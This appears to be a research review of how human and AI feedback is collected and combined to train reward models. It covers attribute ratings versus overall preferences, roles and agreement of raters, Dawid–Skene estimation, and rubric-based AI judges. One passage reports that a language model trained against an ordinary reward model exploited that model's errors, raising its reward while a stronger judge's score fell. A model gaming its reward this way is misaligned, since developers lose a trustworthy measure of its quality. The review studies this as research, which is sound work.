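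The gain is small, though. Some HelpSteer2 prompts overlapped with RewardBench. When the researchers removed these and retrained the combined model, it scored 93.3%, but they didn't retrain the helpfulness-only model this way. The combined model also used more human judgements, and nobody tested whether another helpfulness rating for each response would have worked as well.

Cleaning the labels mattered more than combining the two kinds. The team kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. Without these steps, the combined model's score fell from 93.7% to 92.3%. But some of the discarded disagreement may have reflected different priorities, and a model gets no credit for capturing those on a benchmark with one right answer for each item.

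The team's next preference dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), had no published attribute ratings. Raters gave an overall preference, its strength and a reason of one or two sentences. The team put more effort into harder prompts and specialist raters, such as people with science degrees for science questions. Raters also made some separate judgements by recording specific faults, including incorrect or missing information, but the team didn't release these records.

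### Tests with a fixed budget

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of cost. It started with about 5,000 AI-generated images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people for how well it suited a purpose such as a phone background. One kind of reward model predicted the average rating directly. The other first predicted up to 12 separate qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the right objects, and then combined them into an overall score.

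The direct model predicted people's ratings better, even when both models had the same number of images. Its advantage was larger on a fixed budget, since the researchers assumed that rating each quality would cost as much as rating the image overall. But the separate ratings came from AI models, not people, so some may have been wrong. The two-step model also couldn't account for anything its list of qualities didn't cover.

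Separate feedback did help in a second, artificial experiment, where the researchers knew every quality that determined the preferences. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) also found that preferences about individual features helped a model learn accurate rewards from fewer examples. Its method relied on changing irrelevant features easily, which the researchers say may be difficult with text. Changing a response's tone, for instance, often changes its length and content too. These results suggest that separate judgements save effort when the list of qualities is complete, but nobody can be sure the list is complete for an open-ended conversation.

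A fairer test with text could use existing data. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each pair of responses. Each rater gave an overall preference and separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A researcher could train one reward model on all four judgements from a single rater and another on the overall preferences of all four raters. Both would use the same pairs and the same number of judgements, although paying four raters costs more because each has to read the responses.

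### Adding separate judgements to overall ones

Other studies find larger gains from combining the two kinds of feedback, but they don't hold the amount of feedback constant. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one reward model to produce both an overall score and a score for each HelpSteer2 attribute. The model computed both from the same internal features, so training on one could improve the other. The table shows the results for the small model Gemma-2B.

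| Training data | Score tested | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 overall preferences | Overall | 64.2% |
| 400,000 overall preferences | Overall | 68.2% |
| HelpSteer2 ratings | Attributes | 55.8% |
| 40,000 preferences and HelpSteer2 ratings | Overall | 71.0% |
| 40,000 preferences and HelpSteer2 ratings | Attributes | 65.4% |

Adding ratings of about 20,000 responses improved the overall score by 6.8 points, while adding 360,000 preferences improved it by 4.0. The larger gain may not come from separating the ratings, because HelpSteer2's labels were also unusually clean and included an overall helpfulness rating. The comparison lacks a model trained on just the 40,000 preferences and the helpfulness ratings. Since helpfulness alone did slightly better in NVIDIA's comparison, it might account for much of the gain here.

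Equal weighting also partly explains the low attribute scores. The joint model's attribute score is a plain average, so verbosity counts as much as correctness, even though verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness.

A newer approach lets raters choose which qualities to mention. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn paragraphs that people had written about individual responses into yes-or-no statements, such as "code readability: no". They kept a statement only if every other rater of that response had mentioned a similar quality. This reduced 1.2 million statements to about 100,000, covering 1,414 qualities. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and a majority supported the extracted statement in 88.9% of cases.

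The researchers then trained reward models to predict whether a response met a given criterion. They report that these models can outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on the same prompts and responses. Their best scored 86.2% on RM-Bench, a harder alternative to RewardBench, compared with 82.4% for the best conventional reward model in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, though models trained on the same data to write out a judgement did better. But the advantage may come from the extra writing in the training data. Up to three people wrote between 50 and 250 words about each response, which takes far longer than choosing one of two responses and adding a sentence. A user can also tell the finished model which criterion to apply, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow.

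Researchers may be able to get some of the benefit without collecting separate scores. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), preferences from raters who saw only the conversation and two responses improved a reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when raters also saw guidelines and a list of desirable qualities for each prompt, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and AI models to help them. The three conditions used different but similar sets of prompts, and reward models trained on these sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points. The extra 0.7 points from the guidelines could therefore be mostly noise, but the larger gain from search engines and AI models is harder to explain that way.

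### Predicting overall choices from separate ones

If separate judgements predict overall preferences well, a developer who collects only the separate ones loses little. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that they do for recorded speech. Native Japanese listeners heard an English recording and two Japanese versions. They compared the versions on speaker similarity, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, with ties allowed, and then had to choose an overall winner. Three listeners judged each pair.

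Adding up the votes on the five dimensions with equal weights predicted 93.0% of the overall choices. The researchers fitted only a simple conversion from the total to a probability, and tested it on different pairs. Equal weights may have worked partly because listeners called 55.1% of the separate comparisons ties. If one version has better timing and the other four dimensions are tied, any positive weight on timing picks the same winner.

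This shows that the five dimensions covered most of what distinguished the overall winners, but not that listeners chose by considering each dimension. A halo effect could produce an equally high figure. A developer could test for this by having one group judge the dimensions and another choose the winners. If prediction accuracy stayed close to 93%, the dimensions would look much more like independent evidence.

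Huo and colleagues also used about 300 of the human comparisons to help an AI model label more recordings. The model's agreement with people on the separate dimensions rose by 6.3 points, but its accuracy on overall choices didn't noticeably improve (a change of −1.5 points, 95% confidence interval −7.0 to 4.0).

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) asked which qualities predict people's preferences between models' explanations of mathematical and logical problems. They scored explanations on 12 attributes, trained a model to predict human preferences from those scores, and estimated how much each attribute affected the predictions. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the most influential in both datasets they studied.

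They define plausibility as whether an explanation sounds right, regardless of whether it is. Its importance could therefore mean that people reward convincing mistakes. But correct explanations usually sound right too, so the analysis can't reliably separate plausibility from correctness. Three AI models produced most of the attribute scores, and the three lead researchers scored a small sample. The results also depended on the scorer. Conciseness made an explanation more likely to win according to one AI model's scores and less likely according to another's.

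Raters' own explanations have a similar limit. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons people gave for their choices in HelpSteer2-Preference. About 61% mentioned correctness and 24% mentioned length, while only 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views or a match with the user's style. But the guidelines had told raters to prioritize following instructions and correctness, and few people would write that they chose a response because it agreed with the user. A reward model trained to write these reasons before choosing a winner scored 88.1% on RewardBench, below the 90.0% scored by the same kind of model trained only to name the winner.

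### From benchmark scores to trained models

Several of the comparisons above use RewardBench, but a higher score there doesn't guarantee a better language model. Wang and colleagues stopped using it in *HelpSteer3-Preference* because the best reward models scored above 95% and some items contained unintended clues. In the mathematics items, for example, correct and incorrect responses presented their final answers in different formats, so a reward model could choose correctly without checking the mathematics.

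HelpSteer2-Preference includes one well-matched test of trained language models. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct either on the preferences or on pairs made from the helpfulness ratings. An AI judge compared each trained model's responses with another model's on two sets of prompts.

| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
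| None (starting model) | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Overall preferences | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Pairs made from helpfulness ratings | 32.6% | 47.7% |

The 7.8-point gap on AlpacaEval is more than three times its standard error. Reward models trained on the same two kinds of label differed by only 0.8 points on RewardBench. A small difference on RewardBench can therefore accompany a much larger one on AlpacaEval.

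The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can matter even more. With the same reward model, one algorithm produced a language model that scored 43.8% on AlpacaEval, and another produced one that scored 57.6%. A developer comparing forms of feedback would need to use the same algorithm for each form, and preferably repeat the comparison with other algorithms.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their reward models by training language models against them. With an ordinary reward model, the language model's reward kept rising, but its score from a larger reward model eventually fell, a sign that it was exploiting the ordinary model's errors. With the jointly trained reward model, both scores kept rising. This is encouraging, but the larger reward model was a substitute for human judges, and the joint model still had the advantage of extra labels. In a further test with a stronger reward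 model and unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary version showed no clear sign of the problem.

Wang and colleagues didn't train language models against the two reward models that matter most here, one with all five ratings and the other with only helpfulness. The 0.6-point difference between these reward models on RewardBench could disappear during training or grow, as the difference between preferences and converted ratings did.

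## Who should judge each dimension, and how should their work be checked?

The best judge of a response depends on the question. A pharmacist can say whether a dose is safe but has no special expertise on whether a joke is offensive, and a company can decide for itself how chatty its product should be. A developer who asks about each dimension separately can put the questions to different people. The answers also need different checks, because the usual checks reward raters for agreeing, which makes sense only when a question has one right answer.

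### Three roles for raters

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives three reasons why a developer might act on a rater's judgement. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative group of the public that the developer has agreed to follow.

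The roles differ most when raters and designers disagree. If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them. If the raters are providing evidence, the disagreement gives the designers a reason to reconsider. If the raters have authority, the designers have a reason to follow the raters' decision even if they still think it is wrong.

The table shows what Coyne thinks each role requires.

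| Role | Whom to choose | Sample question | How to check | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to choose as the designers would | Which best fits company policy? | Designers' own answers, or agreement between raters | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Usually one verdict |
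| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of the above | The share giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of the above | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Coyne puts InstructGPT in the "extension" category. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred contractors who matched their labels at least 75% of the time. In early research at Anthropic, crowdworkers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and the team didn't screen them for agreement. Coyne puts this research in the "evidence" category.

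Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose. A developer who wants to learn a community's standards but dismisses raters who disagree with staff will mostly learn what staff think. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply the company's standards, their own or the public's. Coyne suggests that this guessing may partly explain why raters often disagree. A company might also present decisions as the public's while keeping control of them, and so appear less responsible for any harm.

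### Accuracy, offensiveness and tone

Coyne recommends splitting feedback into dimensions and choosing a role for the annotators in each. For factual accuracy, their judgments should serve as evidence about the facts, and for offensiveness, as evidence about a community's views. For style, the role should be extension, meaning that annotators apply the company's own preferences, since the product belongs to the company.

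Checking whether raters agree about accuracy won't reveal an error they all share, a limit that also applies to Slashdot's metamoderation. Accuracy raters therefore need expertise or time to look things up, and some of their questions should have known answers.

For offensiveness, the share of raters who find a response offensive matters more than the majority verdict. If 30% of a representative panel finds a response offensive, a majority vote records it as acceptable, the same as a response that offends nobody. It also matters who is on the panel. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) cites research in which changing the members of a simulated jury changed 14% of verdicts on whether comments were toxic.

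A dimension can be too broad to give to one kind of rater, even if its name sounds specific. Tone, for example, covers two questions. The company's designers should judge whether a reply is as informal as the company wants. But Coyne elsewhere lists whether a tone is culturally appropriate among the standards that a community sets, and a designer in California may be a poor judge of what sounds rude in Japan. Political topics can also involve two questions. Who won the 2020 US election is a fact, but Coyne would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should answer that question.

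Running several kinds of panel costs more, and somebody still has to weigh the results against one another. Coyne replies that an overall preference already contains hidden weights, and cites a study in which feedback on separate aspects outperformed overall judgements. The closest comparison in the previous section, however, found no such benefit. The argument about roles doesn't depend on better benchmark scores, because separate ratings would still let a developer ask a doctor about a dose without also adopting the doctor's taste in humour.

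### Measuring agreement

Two raters who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters mark responses as acceptable or offensive and agree on 80% of them. If each calls about 82% of responses acceptable, they would agree on about 70% by chance, since 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.33, which means the raters achieved a third of the possible improvement over chance. If each had called half of the responses acceptable, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% would give a kappa of 0.60. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and can handle more than two raters. Both measures equal 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

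Kappa can be low for accurate raters when almost every item belongs in the same category. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes two raters who are each 90% accurate on a task where 95% of items have the same label. The paper calculates a kappa slightly below zero by treating 90% as their rate of agreement, but if they make mistakes independently, they agree 82% of the time and their kappa is still only about 0.25. A developer looking for rare faults therefore shouldn't dismiss raters on kappa alone.

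High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. As Passonneau and Carpenter point out, two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly.

### Estimating each rater's errors

Kappa also doesn't show which rater to believe when two disagree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method developed for medical records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

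The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It compares each rater's answers with those labels to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake. It then uses the estimated error rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be true, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter give a numerical example, which we can apply to spotting factual errors. Suppose 20% of responses contain an error, and the method has estimated these rates for three raters:

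| Rater | Flags responses that contain an error | Flags responses that don't | Verdict on this response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Flagged |
| B | 65% | 30% | Flagged |
| C | 90% | 20% | Not flagged |

The probability that the response contains an error and receives this combination of ratings is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that it contains no error and receives the same combination is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The chance of an error is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though two of the three raters flagged one. The figure is low partly because errors are uncommon. But even if half of all responses contained errors, it would be only 34%, because A and B raise many false alarms and C rarely misses a real error.

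The Dawid–Skene method works well when each item has a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated raters, two of whom were usually wrong. With five labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4% of the true labels, compared with 87.3% for a majority vote. When mediocre raters replaced those two, the advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points.

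### Honest disagreement

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true label, so it treats any disagreement as somebody's mistake. Suppose ten people judge 100 responses. All ten find 20 offensive and 40 harmless. The other 40 are jokes about religion, which six people find acceptable and four find offensive.

The explanation that best fits these answers is that the jokes are acceptable and the four objectors are unreliable. Under that explanation, 80 responses are acceptable and each objector appears to have wrongly flagged 40 of them, an error rate of 50%, while the other six raters appear to have made no errors. A developer who dismissed the raters who seemed least reliable would remove everyone who objected to the jokes. Collecting more judgements from the same ten people would only increase the method's statistical confidence in this explanation.

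*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys alternatives that preserve disagreement. NUTMEG, a 2025 method, estimates separate labels and error rates for each demographic group. It could recover both opinions of the jokes if the two camps matched the demographic groups. But Xu and Jurgens warn that a group's average doesn't reliably predict its members' individual answers, and that for some tasks demographic traits explain little of the disagreement. The Community Notes model avoids this problem by inferring raters' viewpoints from their ratings.

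Another option is to compare raters with themselves. Someone who objects to the same joke twice is expressing a stable opinion, whatever the majority thinks, so repeating a few items can reveal carelessness without penalising dissent. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a dataset about harmful prompts, they compared the scores people gave to pairs of paraphrased prompts. About 71% of the pairs had scores within 15 points of each other, but 17% had scores more than 30 points apart.

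Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of this inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it when hiring. A rater can also be consistent and still misunderstand the question, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting" every time. Developers could detect such misunderstandings by asking raters to explain some of their choices.

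### Agreement on model responses

Raters comparing model responses usually agree more often than they would by chance, but they still often disagree. *TaP* (2025) checked 300 pairs of responses, allowing ties, and found close to 80% agreement, compared with 73% among InstructGPT's contractors.

More specific questions may help raters agree. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged responses against a written criterion supplied for each comparison, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70. But the team removed 15% of the samples because the raters couldn't reach a consensus, so agreement in the finished dataset partly reflects those removals. *The Consensus Trap* warns that agreement scores encourage this practice, since the easiest way to raise them is to remove dissenting people or labels.

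Some disagreement comes from the items being judged. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people, which suggests that the texts or instructions were ambiguous. More ratings may not settle such cases. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as researchers collected more judgements.

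### What lay raters miss

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared how experts, lay people and AI judges rated replies to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. They separated emotional support into soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's account of it. Two clinically trained raters judged 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults judged the same 60 and 30 more, with about three people rating each reply.

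| Comparison | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay people with one another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Two AI judges, each with expert average | 0.67 and 0.72 | 0.71 and 0.65 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

Most of these figures use a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The second row uses a different measure of reliability, so it is only roughly comparable. Averaging removes some individual error, so the last row doesn't show that the AI judges were better than the experts.

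Lay people often missed endorsement even though the form asked about it directly. A majority of them detected it in 18 of the 30 cases where both experts marked it (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). They did better on soothing, finding 86% of the confirmed cases, but they also often reported soothing where the experts saw none.

The two experts are an imperfect standard. They agreed with each other only moderately on endorsement, and the 30 cases leave out any they disputed. The lay average matched the expert average on endorsement about as well as one expert matched the other. Endorsement seems hard for everyone to judge, and two experts are too few to settle where it occurs.

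An overall rating would have revealed even less. According to the AI judges, the model endorsed users' accounts more when it played a friend than when it played a therapist, yet lay people rated the two styles almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. In Coyne's terms, whether a reply endorses someone's account is a question of fact that trained raters should help answer. The people who receive a reply should judge whether it is comforting, but the lay raters in this study were reading replies to strangers.

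### Near-chance agreement on stories

Creative writing is an extreme case of disagreement between judges. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology students compared 60 pairs of short stories by AI models, choosing the better story on five dimensions and overall. Ties weren't allowed, so two students would agree half the time by chance. They agreed on 51.9% of overall preferences, and on between 52.1% (narrative complexity) and 59.2% (empathy) of the judgements on separate dimensions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.07.

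The researchers argue that the students had different tastes. Some students' overall choices followed engagement and authenticity most closely, while other students drew on several dimensions. For six of the seven students, the kappa between their overall choices and the closest dimension was between 0.47 and 0.83. The researchers say random answers wouldn't produce such agreement.

But a halo effect could produce the same pattern. A student with no real preference might pick a story almost arbitrarily and then favour it on every dimension. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven students agreed, but students choosing by coin flip would all agree on about one pair in 60, so three is only weak evidence of shared judgement. The students did spend time on the task, with median times per pair of 108 to 418 seconds. Showing them some pairs again would have been a better test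 of whether their preferences were real.

Dawid–Skene would still return a "true" winner for each pair and a reliability score for each student. To learn what readers like, it would be more accurate to report that a story won four of seven votes, and better to ask many more than seven readers.

### Training on estimated reliability

Some reward models estimate each rater's reliability. Liu and colleagues describe a common approach that gives each rater one number for how closely their choices follow the underlying scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, that number can multiply the gap between two responses' scores. With a gap of 0.4, a rater whose number is 1 picks the better response 60% of the time, one whose number is 5 picks it 88% of the time, and one whose number is 0 is guessing. Liu and colleagues note that a single number can't vary with the context. A rater who is excellent at checking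 code but poor at judging tone would need a separate number for each dimension.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used the Dawid–Skene approach to clean preference labels before training language models on them directly. They estimated whether response A was better, response B was better or the two were tied, dropped the ties, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on helpfulness judgements from 227 raters in MultiPref. The figures are win rates against another model, and those for AlpacaEval are adjusted for length.

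| Labels used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Reliability estimates | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Reliability estimates and weighting | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The full method improved 32 of 36 results across two datasets, two models and three training methods. It's less clear that identifying reliable raters caused the improvement. The method treated 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so it also removed many more close calls. For HelpSteer2, the team didn't know who gave each label, so they used the label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater. Most results still improved. Huang and colleagues found systematic differences between the positions, but dropping contested pairs might have helped regardless of who gave the labels. A useful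 comparison would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those with the closest votes, without estimating raters' reliability.

### Reviewing the labels

Slashdot's metamoderation left bad votes in place, but a developer can have a second person correct a label before training. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, describes an elaborate version of this check. Two of its 29 professional raters label each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement. They discuss any differences using written guidelines, not personal opinion. Unresolved cases go to managers and eventually to the developers, and further reviewers check the results.

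This process suits questions the designers are entitled to settle, such as house style. If it were used to judge offensiveness, the developers' own view would replace a record of how people disagree.

For questions with right answers, a developer can save money by using a third rater only when the first two disagree. In the earlier estimate for InstructGPT's contractors, each rater is right 84% of the time and two raters agree on 73% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent and the third rater is equally good, about 93% of the final labels are right. That matches the accuracy of a majority vote of three, but the developer pays for an average of 2.27 judgements per pair instead of three.

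However, nobody reviews a mistake that both raters make. In this example such mistakes affect only 2.6% of pairs, but they would be more common if confident falsehoods tended to fool both raters. A developer should therefore also have an expert judge some of the pairs on which the raters agreed, preferably without seeing their verdict.

Cheems's team refined its process over more than six months of producing datasets, but that experience doesn't show how much the reviews improved the labels. To test this directly, researchers could review a random half of the labels, spend the same amount of money on extra first-stage judgements for the other half, and compare both halves with answers that experts had established separately.

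## Do AI judges keep separate criteria apart?

AI judges don't reliably keep criteria apart. An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a human rater. It can apply dozens of criteria at little cost, but its verdict on one criterion often changes when it considers others at the same time. Asking about each criterion in a separate call reduces this problem, though there is much less evidence that it makes the verdicts more accurate.

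### From a rubric to a reward

Much decomposed feedback now comes from models because people can't score responses as fast as a language model writes them during reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 20,000 medical prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each, and sampled 16 responses to every prompt. Judging each criterion separately takes about 2.4 million verdicts for one pass through the prompts, which would be 40,000 hours of human work at a minute per verdict.

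Their procedure starts with a language model that reads a prompt and a reference answer, then writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging responses to that prompt. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then writes its 16 responses, and an AI judge (GPT-4o-mini) decides whether each response meets each criterion. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

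Reward = total weight of the criteria met/total weight of all criteria

One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its rubric has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending a safe first dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. The researchers gave these four types weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so the seven criteria total 5.3. A response that met every criterion except the safe dose would score 4.3/5.3 = 0.81.

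Gunjal and colleagues got the best overall results from a simpler version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric but returns a single score from 1 to 10.

### What a rubric adds

The table shows how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did on HealthBench after training with each of five rewards. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. The judge always gave one overall score per response, but the information it worked from differed from row to row.

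| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the worst and best results, and turning that answer into a rubric adds the other 4.2. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement there may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids this problem, the rubric method beat a plain overall score by up to 7% in relative terms.

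These results show that a judge gives more useful rewards when it is told what to look for. The version that scored each criterion separately did slightly worse than the version that was only given the rubric, so the results don't show that separate scores help. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether a response was concise, also did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

Later work has extended the method to more tasks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for questions with known answers. The study found that combining the two worked better than using either alone. *RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents. But a rubric might improve on automatic checks and still be no better than an overall score from the same judge.

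### How closely the criteria move together

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four AI judges compare models' responses to 500 difficult prompts. The judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. They had instructions not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlation between most pairs was above 0.93.

As with human ratings, some of this correlation may reflect real differences in quality. The models compared included GPT-4 and OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022 that probably did worse on nearly every criterion. Human ratings of the same responses would have shown how much correlation to expect.

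*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) made such a comparison using student essays. The study measured how correlated a rater's sub-scores remained after a statistical model accounted for each essay's quality and each rater's strictness. The table shows the results for two sets of essays.

| Essays | Typical AI judge | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
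| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

On this evidence, AI judges are no more prone to the halo effect than trained people. Sunkavalli still considers the question open because the originally planned comparison, which used different essays for people and AI judges, suggested that AI judges were more prone to it.

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether a judge's five scores explained its overall verdict. They looked for the formula that best predicted the verdict from the scores, allowing for interactions between criteria.

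| Judge | Share of variation in verdicts explained by the criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained part as implicit bias. That label seems too strong, because the instructions asked judges to decide each criterion's weight for each prompt, while the formula used the same weights throughout. DeepSeek also gave no usable answer in about 13–17% of cases, which the researchers recorded as ties. These two problems probably don't fully explain the lowest figures, though, since changing the weights makes little difference when the scores rise and fall together. All four judges are also well behind current models, so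 the exact percentages may be out of date.

### Famous names and irrelevant facts

Information outside the criteria can also affect a judge. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked a language model which of two business models was more likely to succeed, and added a sentence naming a backer of one of them. Compared with using an unknown name, naming Peter Thiel shifted the answers by 12.7 percentage points and naming Elon Musk shifted them by 13.2.

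The researchers call this a halo effect, but a famous backer can bring money and attention, which might help a business succeed. Asking which description was better written would have been a cleaner test. The researchers also used only one pair of business models, with 20 answers for each name, so the effect could be larger or smaller for other pairs.

AI judges can also differ from people when they consider only one question. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people and AI models judge whether a fact about a user should affect the response to a prompt. Across 3,969 pairs of facts and prompts, three human raters each marked about 20% as relevant, while five AI models marked 40–60%. One model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question because the response could link the explanation to "creative processes".

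The models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.60) more than the people did (0.43), but agreement between models and people was only 0.30. Combining several AI judges is therefore unlikely to make their verdicts match people's. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which defined a fact as relevant if it would affect the response in any way. The models may have applied this definition more literally than the people did. After a pilot, the team dropped two of the seven people because their shares of yes and no answers were far from the others', so the remaining raters may agree with one another more than people in general would.

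### One criterion per call

Many researchers already ask AI judges about each criterion separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so by default to avoid halo effects. When Sunkavalli tested this approach on six cheaper models, the median leftover correlation between sub-scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The approach helped five of the six models but needed five calls per essay instead of one. The test was exploratory, so it would be worth repeating.

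*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how often verdicts change when a judge applies the whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of criteria, but because a response could have up to ten criteria, only 36% of responses kept all their verdicts. Judges repeating an identical task gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so random variation alone doesn't explain these changes. Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts.

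The researchers then trained judges to make their joint verdicts match their separate ones. On science questions, this raised agreement between the two for the smaller Qwen3-8B from 77% to 91%. Because a judge can be consistently wrong, they also compared the medical verdicts with those of GPT-4.1 as a rough check on accuracy. The table shows the results before training.

| Judge | Separate calls: agreement with GPT-4.1 | One joint call: agreement with GPT-4.1 |
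|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The two larger judges did slightly better with separate calls, while the two smaller ones did worse. The researchers suggest that related criteria can sometimes provide useful context. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so a comparison with physicians' verdicts would be more informative.

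Other studies also found that scoring each criterion in a separate call changes the scores. When Camuffo and colleagues had four models score one business plan on ten criteria, separate calls usually changed a score by less than 10 points out of 100, and by 15 at most. Feuer and colleagues found that scores changed a lot but the judges' ranking of the models changed little, and they concluded that asking everything at once didn't cause the problems they had found. However, models as different as GPT-4 and OPT-125m would probably keep the same order under many scoring methods.

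### Yes-or-no items and checkable evidence

Yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up, but the format can change the answer. Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether one business model was better than another. It almost always answered "no" when it had to choose between "yes" and "no", but leaned towards "yes" when it answered on a five-point scale or gave a probability.

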